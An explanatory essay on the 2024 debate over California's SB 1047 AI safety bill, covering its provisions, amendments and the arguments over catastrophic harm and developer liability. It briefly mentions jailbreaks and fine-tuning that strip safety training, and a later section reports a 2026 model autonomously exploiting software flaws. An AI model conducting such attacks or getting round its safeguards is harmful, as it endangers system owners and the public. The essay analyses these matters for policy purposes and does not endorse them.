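# The opinion-page debate over California's SB 1047 AI safety bill in 2024

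## What the bill required and how it changed during the debate

The California legislature passed SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wanted companies building the largest AI models to guard against disasters such as a biological attack or the shutdown of a power grid. For most of that year, scientists, company founders, lobbyists, law professors and newspaper editors argued over the bill in Fortune, TIME, the Los Angeles Times, The Nation and elsewhere. According to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM, Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system." On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject.

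A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. A developer trains one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using huge quantities of text and other data. Training takes enormous computing power, and Wiener's bill defined the models it covered by the amount and cost of that power.

### The text that reached the governor

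The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the final form sent to Governor Newsom, applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could rise only with inflation.

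These thresholds were high for 2024, and Wiener was legislating for the next generation of models. In its June analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

The law's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which the enrolled text defined as any of the following, if a covered model caused or materially enabled it:

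- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime, of a kind requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if a person did it;
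- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capacity to fully shut down any covered model under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would take reasonable care (the ordinary standard of negligence law) to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which testing procedure it would use, and under what conditions it would shut a model down. The developer could choose its own tests, but the description had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted, and show the attorney general the full version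 on request.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 1 January 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

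These duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", meaning unmodified copies, some altered copies, and copies combined with other software. The definition included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading it left out cheaper alterations, which looks like a drafting slip. The developer's testing procedure still had to address every kind of alteration.

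Employees could take their concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not stop or punish them. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, and it applied even if the dangerous model fell below the bill's thresholds. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints.

The attorney general could sue over a violation and seek an injunction, damages and a civil penalty. A developer who broke the safety rules faced the civil penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be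 $10 million and then $30 million.

The bill also provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, industry, academics, and weapons and security experts, to approve the state's regulations. Another provision concerned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups computing power they could not afford. The Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), an editorial in favor of the bill, said that SB 1047 would "create CalCompute". The enrolled text only required a 14-member consortium to draft a framework for the cluster, and only after the legislature had budgeted money for it.

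### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quoted its text at length that week in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. That version differs a good deal from the one the legislature passed. It had no dollar threshold. It covered a model if training used more than 10^26 operations, or if the model could be expected to perform about as well as models of that size on standard tests. Before training, the developer could make a "positive safety determination", certifying under penalty of perjury that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not certify this faced a long list of duties. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would charge fees to pay for supervision.

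The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. By 5 June, the $100 million floor had been added and the clause about similar performance had been removed. The safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company cannot test a model it has not yet trained. The Assembly committee agreed that the mechanism was confusing and removed it on 18 June. This was a mixed result for the Chamber, because every developer of a covered model now had to meet the full set of duties.

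The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, where the earlier text had provided only for an optional scheme to accredit auditors. It placed the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board and narrowed the shutdown wording that had alarmed open-source developers.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists further amended versions dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Wiener made the largest concessions to industry on 15 August, when he amended the bill in response to companies' advice. These amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". By the final votes, the text also included the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which was absent in June, and limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Commentators on both sides tended to describe the amendments as steadily softening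 the bill. On the whole they did, although the date for compulsory audits moved up from 2028 to 2026.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the amended version the next day by 30 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced different counts, giving the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 on the day it took place and the Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The counts probably differ because members can add or change votes after a roll call. The legislative record at FastDemocracy lists 48 names in favor in the Assembly. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it twenty days later, calling it too broad (Fortune, 2024).

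### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means that they worked on it with its author and campaigned for it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, are among the researchers journalists call the "godfathers" of AI. Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in favor of it.

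OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should handle serious AI risks because they were a matter of national security, according to a report in The Nation (2024). A Microsoft lobbyist told the magazine that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom in August to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi opposed it as "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported on the eve of the Assembly vote.

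Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly gave the bill qualified support after the August amendments and before either house had voted on them. The Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin (2024), in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, credits the company with requesting specific changes, many of which Wiener adopted. Its chief executive then judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while still finding parts of it concerning or ambiguous. Lin places this statement after the legislature's final vote, but Reuters reported it on 23 August, in a story linked from Ng's article against the bill, TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024).

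### The opinion pieces on the same calendar

Most of the articles in the debate were op-eds, which are signed pieces by outside contributors whose views the publication does not vouch for. An editorial is unsigned and gives the position of the publication's editorial board. On 8 August, the Los Angeles Times ran a pair of op-eds on one page, Last and Lekas (2024). Simon Last, co-founder of the software company Notion, supported the bill, and Paul Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, opposed it. Two weeks later, the newspaper published an editorial supporting the bill.

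In May 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen declared the AI safety movement dead in his Bloomberg Opinion column. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024) that the movement had peaked with the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop developing their most advanced systems for six months. The Irish Times also ran the column, as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), on 23 May, two days after 32 California senators voted for SB 1047, the movement's most ambitious bill.

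People who played a large part in the campaign wrote the remaining op-eds. Fei-Fei Li's *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024) opened the August exchange in Fortune, and Yoshua Bengio replied there with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors, wrote *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* for TIME. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, defended the bill in The Nation with *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024).

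| Date (2024) | The bill | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced: no dollar threshold, certification under penalty of perjury | Ball in Hyperdimensional, same week (against) |
| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32 to 1 | Cowen, May (against the safety movement) |
| 5 June | Text now has the $100 million floor | |
| 18–20 June | Committee removes the exemption and makes audits compulsory from 2028 | |
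| 3 July | Further amended text | |
| 6 August | | Li (against) |
| 8 August | | Last and Lekas (one for, one against) |
| 15 August | Wiener's main concessions; printed text dated 19 August | Bengio, that morning (for) |
| 22 August | Last amended text | Los Angeles Times editorial (for) |
| 27 August | | Hendrycks (for) |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it, 48 to 16 | |
| 29 August | Senate agrees, 30 to 9 | Ng in TIME (against) |
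| 30 August | | Lessig (for) |
| 9 September | Bill reaches the governor | |
| 19 September | | Lin (for) |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The dates matter because several of these writers attacked or defended wording that was later changed or removed. Ball quoted the February text accurately, but by September his post was out of date because the bill had lost the performance clause, the perjury penalty and the fee-charging division. Lekas warned on 8 August of "civil and criminal liability", and the reference to criminal liability had some basis until the bill changed a week later.

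Li's op-ed is harder to judge, partly because so many people read it. Her two main objections were to a "kill switch" and to developers' liability for other people's misuse. Wiener changed the wording behind both nine days later, though how far the changes met her objections is debatable. She also described the bill as regulating models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million, although the text had required both since at least 5 June. Journalists kept citing the op-ed after the bill changed. Fortune quoted it on 26 August and mentioned it again when reporting the veto.

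Last, who supported the bill, also misdescribed it, writing that the attorney general could sue where AI caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. That threshold comes from the bill's definition of critical harm, and neither the June version nor the enrolled one required that much harm for a lawsuit. In an article published online on the morning of 15 August, Bengio hoped for "additional key amendments", which came the same day. A week later, the Los Angeles Times board was already using the amended wording, "reasonable care".

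The bill's text did not change after 22 August, so Hendrycks, Ng, Lessig and Lin were all writing about the version that Newsom would receive. Ng conceded that the amendments had made it "less bad". Lessig worked closely from the final wording, but he was correcting the eight members of Congress, who had written their letter in mid-August. He told them that the shutdown duty covered only models "controlled by" the developer, which was true of the enrolled bill. In the June text, those words had applied to derivatives and not to the original model, so the members may have been less careless than he suggested.

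By 19 September legislators could no longer amend the bill, and Lin argued that Newsom should sign it despite its flaws. He conceded that the companies' objections were "not frivolous" and expected further changes to the law. But he thought companies would have good reason to help fix an imperfect law that applied to them, and very little reason to work on another bill after a veto.

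## Catastrophic harm: foreseeable danger or speculation?

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended it with the same argument. No single piece sets it out in full, but put together it runs like this:

- AI models more advanced than those of 2024 may soon help someone cause mass casualties or enormous damage.
- Once harm of that kind has happened, nobody can undo it.
- Companies racing to sell these models will not take enough care unless the law makes them.
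- So the law should make developers test their most powerful models, and deal with the dangers they find, before release.

Opponents mainly attacked the claim about danger, which they called hypothetical.

### The case for testing before release

Last devoted one sentence of his Los Angeles Times op-ed to the danger, writing that without reasonable precautions, AI could cause severe harm through automated crime, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. The paper's editorial board gave much the same list and added that experts in the field were calling for action. Sunny Gandhi was vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. In CalMatters' *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*, he insisted that these were not science fiction scenarios, and he too pointed to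 the support of Bengio and Hinton.

Hendrycks cited a warning from Anthropic that AI risks could emerge in "as little as 1-3 years", which was useful evidence because Anthropic would have had to obey the law. Bengio and colleagues admitted in their August letter that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but still considered them "probable and significant enough" to justify testing. They thought some could arrive within years rather than decades.

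None of these writers gave any idea of how likely a catastrophe was or how much testing would lower the odds. Their argument needs both, though the odds don't have to be high. If a law cut the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would save $5 million a year on average, before counting deaths.

Senator Wiener gave more detail in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent on 11 August to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that AI models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. He also cited an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had become "quite good" within a year. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear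 weapons as a possible threat from their own models. This is better evidence than a list of famous supporters, but Wiener described no test that measured how much a model would help someone build a working weapon.

That measurement matters because much dangerous knowledge is already public. One contributor to *My takes on SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found the bill's exception for such knowledge unclear and thought a developer might still be liable for public information that only a specialist would know.

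Several writers argued that the harm would be permanent. The Los Angeles Times board asked whether the technology could be contained once companies had rolled it out, and noted that lawmakers were still trying to catch up on data privacy and social media. Last pointed out that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons were already illegal, and said that the bill provided a way to prevent the harm. Bengio gave the most concrete example, an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but Bengio said "we can never go back" because the model had already been released.

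Deaths are permanent, and a developer cannot recall a model that strangers have downloaded. The argument fits the bill's financial threshold of $500 million in damage less well. Insurers and courts deal with losses that large after they happen, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still change it or switch it off.

Hendrycks also worried about losing the public's trust. In his account, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led regulators to overhaul safety rules, costs rose, and nuclear power stopped expanding for 30 years. He thought a major AI accident could do the same to AI. The example is awkward for him because, by his own telling, the new safety rules made nuclear power less attractive, and he conceded that stricter rules might not have prevented the accident.

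Bengio argued that companies would not do enough by themselves. He wrote that they should not "grade their own homework", and he told TIME that they would not solve these problems while locked in a race for market share. Gandhi wrote that Google and Meta had made grand promises about AI safety and were now lobbying against a bill that would turn those promises into law. The Los Angeles Times board recalled other occasions when technology leaders had said they welcomed regulation and then fought specific proposals. Lessig added that whistleblowers had already revealed companies failing to follow their own safety protocols. Last said little on this point, noting only that technology executives had themselves asked Congress for regulation.

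A company may oppose a bill because of its penalties or drafting and still keep its promises. But its opposition suggests that it would prefer a promise it can drop later.

Hendrycks, like Bengio and colleagues, also argued that if the skeptics were right that the risks were imaginary, developers had no reason to fear liability. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, made the same argument after the Assembly vote, in the discussion under his blog post *In Support of SB 1047*. The argument holds for damages after a disaster, but not for the bill's other duties, such as the yearly audit, which a developer had to meet even if nothing ever went wrong.

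Neil, a reader of Aaronson's blog, argued that courts would use the companies' safety plans to decide whether they had acted reasonably, so each company would protect itself by filing the same plan as everyone else. If that plan had a flaw, they would all fail in the same way.

### Cars, aircraft and medicines

Almost every supporter compared AI with products the law already regulates. Last's examples were cars, airplanes and prescription drugs. Bengio added food, electrical appliances and building codes, and Hendrycks used the older example of railroad signals. Bengio and colleagues complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops.

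The comparison of AI models to drugs and aircraft holds on the main point. The law often requires makers of dangerous products to test them before sale, because customers cannot inspect a drug trial or an aircraft's wiring, and bystanders never agreed to the risk. Both reasons also apply to an AI model that could help someone shut down a power grid.

The comparison with drugs and aircraft made the bill sound stricter than it was. The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a new drug before it goes on sale, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each new aircraft design. SB 1047 gave no agency that kind of power and left the decision to the developer. Carmakers are a closer match because they certify their own vehicles, but they do so against detailed federal standards.

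Frontier AI had no agreed testing standards in 2024, as Lekas pointed out in his reply to Last. Lofgren made the same objection in her letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that developers lacked the standardized evaluations they would need to judge with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. Engineers who crash-test a car have agreed beforehand on the speed, the dummy and the injuries that count as a failure. Nobody had settled the equivalent for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, such as which questions to ask it or how much help would be too much.

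Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just issued detailed draft guidance, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House they would do this sort of testing. If lawmakers waited for standards to become completely clear, he wrote, they would never pass anything. Gandhi argued in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter to the House Democrats, that the bill would itself push developers to improve the tests.

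Lofgren had also claimed that the bill forced companies to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist. Lessig and Gandhi both rejected this, and Lessig explained that developers only had to consider such guidance. Lessig was right about the enrolled text, but a developer with no standard to follow still had to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable", and the bill barred release if it was. The company could judge the risk too harshly or too leniently, and without a shared test neither it nor the attorney general could easily prove whether the risk was unreasonable.

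Another weakness in Hendrycks's history of safety rules is that governments introduced many of the rules only after people had died. Americans drove for decades before the law required seat belts in new cars. One of Aaronson's readers, Ilay, compared SB 1047 to regulating the first car manufacturers before anyone had died in an accident. Supporters could reply that a society can learn from car crashes one at a time, whereas a single engineered epidemic might kill millions before anyone learned from it. That is a good answer, but it relies on the claim that the harm would be irreversible rather than on the history of cars.

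Opponents used the same products in their comparisons. Lekas likened the bill to halting production of a medicine because someone had taken an overdose. In its commentary on the veto, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likened the bill to penalizing carmakers for accidents. Both comparisons are mainly about who should be held responsible for misuse. The medicine comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Food and Drug Administration does consider a drug's potential for abuse before approving it.

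### What opponents meant by "hypothetical"

In her letter to Wiener, Lofgren complained that SB 1047 was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, including misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and job losses. She saw ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination, but little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties or produced weapons.

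On 15 August she repeated the argument to Newsom with seven other California Democrats, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill would bring "very little public safety benefit".

Wiener had already told Lofgren that he was concerned with harms that were catastrophic "though not necessarily existential", and that human extinction was not the bill's subject. He also objected to critics who brought up *The Terminator*. The bill's definition of critical harm supports him, and the members may have accepted this. In the letter to Newsom, four days after Wiener's reply, they complained of "extreme misuse scenarios" as well as existential risks. When Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the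 Assembly on 19 August, they dropped the word "existential" and objected to "speculative misuse".

Other opponents invoked science fiction. Todd O'Boyle, of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. After the veto, the columnist Steven Greenhut approvingly quoted Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as saying that the real risks of AI were hazards such as deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign propaganda, "rather than an army of robots with red laser eyes". Greenhut's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen* gives no date or occasion for the remark, so Obernolte may not have been talking about SB 1047.

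The image describes the bill poorly. Only one of the listed harms required a model to act with limited human oversight, and a $500 million computer fraud could have qualified.

*California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, faulted SB 1047's supporters. It traced the bill to a movement whose wealthy donors funded warnings of human extinction, and said that legislators elsewhere were turning to "evidence-based" rules. The Center for AI Safety did warn of extinction, but people who fear extinction can still write a bill about smaller disasters. The article did not discuss the bill's definition of critical harm.

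Ng's position was milder than his language. In TIME, he urged Newsom not to give in to "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms", but in the same paragraph he called for research to find harms nobody had yet identified, so that lawmakers could target harmful applications. He therefore accepted that AI might pose undiscovered dangers, and he disagreed with the bill's supporters about what to do before anyone found them. After the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that regulation should follow "science, not science-fiction".

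Critics used "hypothetical" in these pieces to mean that the harm had not happened, that it was improbable, or that nobody could measure it.

AI had not caused a catastrophic harm by 2024, and Lessig said that no one claimed it had. Gandhi came closest to disputing this when he told the House Democrats that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He said that AI systems had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons and that researchers had modified GPT-4 to do some rudimentary hacking. These are capabilities that fall well short of a critical harm as the bill defined it.

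Still, the absence of a disaster so far is not a reason to reject a bill meant to prevent the first one. Lessig asked whether the lack of mass casualties from bioengineering was a reason to leave it unregulated. In the Los Angeles Times, Lin warned that a veto would probably rule out regulation until a catastrophe occurred.

The eight members of Congress said little about the harder question of whether a catastrophe was improbable. A lack of evidence counts against a danger only if someone has looked for it with methods that would have found it, and the members described the science as immature.

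Lofgren and Eshoo made a better argument in their letter of 19 August. They wrote that the federal government should stop people from making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with a model's help by controlling the physical tools needed to build them, and that robust controls already existed for many of these threats. If the controls work, a model's advice adds little to the danger. This is a serious reason to think part of the bill unnecessary, but it does not apply to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

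The complaint about measurement was well founded, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that catastrophe was improbable, because someone who cannot measure a risk does not know that it is small. Lofgren wanted the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, and after the veto she said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Gandhi wanted developers, who have the models and the money, to start producing that data. SB 1047 would have required them to do so, but it would also have banned releases on the basis of test results that nobody yet knew how to interpret. A legislator could consistently have supported the testing requirement and opposed the ban.

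The opponents' own forecasts were also speculative, because the bill had never been in force. Greenhut quotes a letter in which prominent technology groups told Newsom that the harms the bill was meant to prevent were "theoretical", while the damage to California's innovation economy was "all too real".

### Harms that were already happening

Li found it most alarming that the bill did not address harms "including bias and deepfakes", and Gandhi conceded to the House Democrats that it did not. The omission is an objection only if passing SB 1047 would have kept lawmakers from dealing with those harms. Lessig compared the argument to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it did nothing about floods. The Los Angeles Times board, replying to the eight members, wrote that good bills on present misuse did not remove the need to prevent future harm.

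Wiener told Lofgren that California's legislators had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI and that about 30 were still pending in August. He listed nine, including bills to label AI-generated political advertisements, to extend the law on revenge porn to deepfakes and to make platforms block deceptive election content. He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 were also opposing these.

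Newsom signed 17 AI-related bills, according to Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, who told Roll Call that they covered deepfakes, data transparency and labeling. So the legislature worked on both kinds of harm in one session. Li's argument is slightly stronger on bias, since Samp's examples did not include discrimination and only one bill on Wiener's list dealt with it directly, by requiring impact assessments for automated decision tools. But nothing suggests that SB 1047 was the reason bias got less attention. If anything, SB 1047 drew news coverage away from the other bills, since Samp said the veto "received all the attention".

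### What Claude Mythos Preview adds

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. It had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits to find weaknesses in their own software with the model. The announcement came about nineteen months after Hendrycks had quoted the company's warning of "1-3 years".

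Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound impressive, so outside assessments matter. The fullest is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. It separates the skill of finding a flaw in software from that of writing an exploit, meaning a working method of using a known flaw to crash a program or take control of it.

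For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests into a single scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the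 new model's advantage was more in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Even so, Epoch rejected the idea that the model was just "hype". It wrote that if such a model became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported that the model was "a step up" over earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed every time. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology news site Digit.

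These results partly address the complaint about measurement. Researchers now have tests of exploit writing that can distinguish between leading models. They have much less for measuring how well models find flaws, because the best models had already nearly maxed out every public test Epoch knew of. Results from a simulated network also may not carry over to a real power grid. Lofgren was right that the science was immature in 2024. But it improved a good deal in under two years without SB 1047, which supports her case for further study more than Gandhi's claim that developers needed a law to push them.

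Supporters have the stronger case on probability. In 2024 they named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a possible harm, and a model that could help with such an attack is now hard to dismiss as science fiction. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk. According to Fox in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report discussed the risk in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents, such as state-level actors using AI for partly autonomous cyberattacks.

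The chance of a disaster on the scale SB 1047 described is still unknown and depends on who can use these models and whether defenders fix their software first. Skeptics noted that no catastrophe had followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Epoch thinks some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to show a difference between the two models. Skill at hacking is also very weak evidence about the danger of biological weapons, and Lofgren and Eshoo's argument about physical tools is no stronger or weaker than it was in 2024.

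Anthropic's restraint in this episode counts against the claim that companies will not restrain themselves. California had enacted SB 53 by then, but according to the California Legislature's analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Still, one company's caution does not show what a rival would have done with the same model. Bengio worried in 2024 that the decision would fall to "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

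Project Glasswing also lends some support to Lekas's warning that SB 1047 would deprive Californians of AI tools that protect them from attacks by other AI. The model that was so good at breaking into software also helped partners such as Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, repair their own software. Anthropic would have had a good case that releasing the model only to selected defenders was lawful under SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, but it would have had to make that judgment itself and, if something went wrong, defend it in court.

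## Liability: should a developer answer for what others do with a model?

Many opponents of SB 1047 argued about blame and said little about how likely a catastrophe was. They asked why the company that built an AI model should pay if a criminal used it to attack a power grid. Their argument was that a developer cannot foresee everything other people will do with its model, that nobody should be liable for what they could not foresee, and that SB 1047 would have made developers liable for it anyway.

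Li made the best-known version of this argument, writing that when someone misused a model, the bill held liable "the party responsible and the original developer", and that no developer could predict every possible use. Two days later, Lekas wrote that the bill would in effect force developers to anticipate and prevent every possible misuse of a model, which he called "simply not possible". The California Chamber of Commerce had already told legislators that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, placed the responsibility on "those who abuse these tools" in a letter signed by about 140 AI start-ups, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety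 bill*.

All of them were right that nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model. Whether that excuses the developer depends on what the law counts as carelessness, and on what the bill required when each of them wrote.

### Negligence and reasonable care

Negligence is civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. California's general rule is in section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cited as existing law. Someone who sues must normally show that the defendant owed them a duty to be careful, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and caused them a real loss as a result. They do not have to prove that the defendant meant any harm. A defendant who took reasonable care is not negligent, even if the harm was severe.

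How much care is reasonable depends on the danger. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability. For example, if an extra round of tests costs $3 million and would lower the chance of a $600 million cyberattack by one percentage point, it would avoid $6 million in expected losses, so a developer who skips it is careless. Judges and juries seldom have figures like these, and they use the formula more as a way of thinking than as a calculation.

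The defendant must also have been able to foresee the danger, but only in general terms. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable for a crash without having known where it would happen. The friend is also to blame, and the injured person can sue both. When a stranger commits a crime, a court will usually ask whether the careless party should have expected that kind of crime.

Developers cannot predict every use of a model, but this is a weak argument against liability because SB 1047 covered a short list of named harms. A company whose model is very good at programming can expect people to try hacking with it, even if the company cannot predict who they will be or whom they will target.

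In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, a letter to his readers written after the Senate's vote in May, Ng pointed out that there was no known defense against fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training, and that people regularly "jailbreak" closed models with prompts that get around the safeguards. He offered this as proof that the bill demanded the impossible. But these weaknesses also make misuse easier to foresee, since a developer who knows that safeguards fail can expect someone to defeat them.

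Lekas's comparison with a misused medicine has the same problem. In 2022, three American drug distributors and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson finalized settlements worth up to $26 billion over the opioid epidemic. State and local governments had accused them of misleading marketing and ignoring suspicious orders, and did not have to argue that the companies should have foreseen each overdose.

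The principle that people should not be liable for what they could not foresee is close to the ordinary rule in negligence. Strict liability is an exception. A company that blasts rock with explosives, for example, generally pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Li and Lekas described SB 1047 as if it worked in much the same way, but their argument fails because the state first had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. Misuse of a model was not enough by itself, under either the text they were criticizing or the final one.

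### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Those rules became easier to satisfy as legislators amended the bill. The original wording, "reasonably exclude", became "reasonable assurance" by early June and "reasonable care" in August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, specified that reasonable assurance did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

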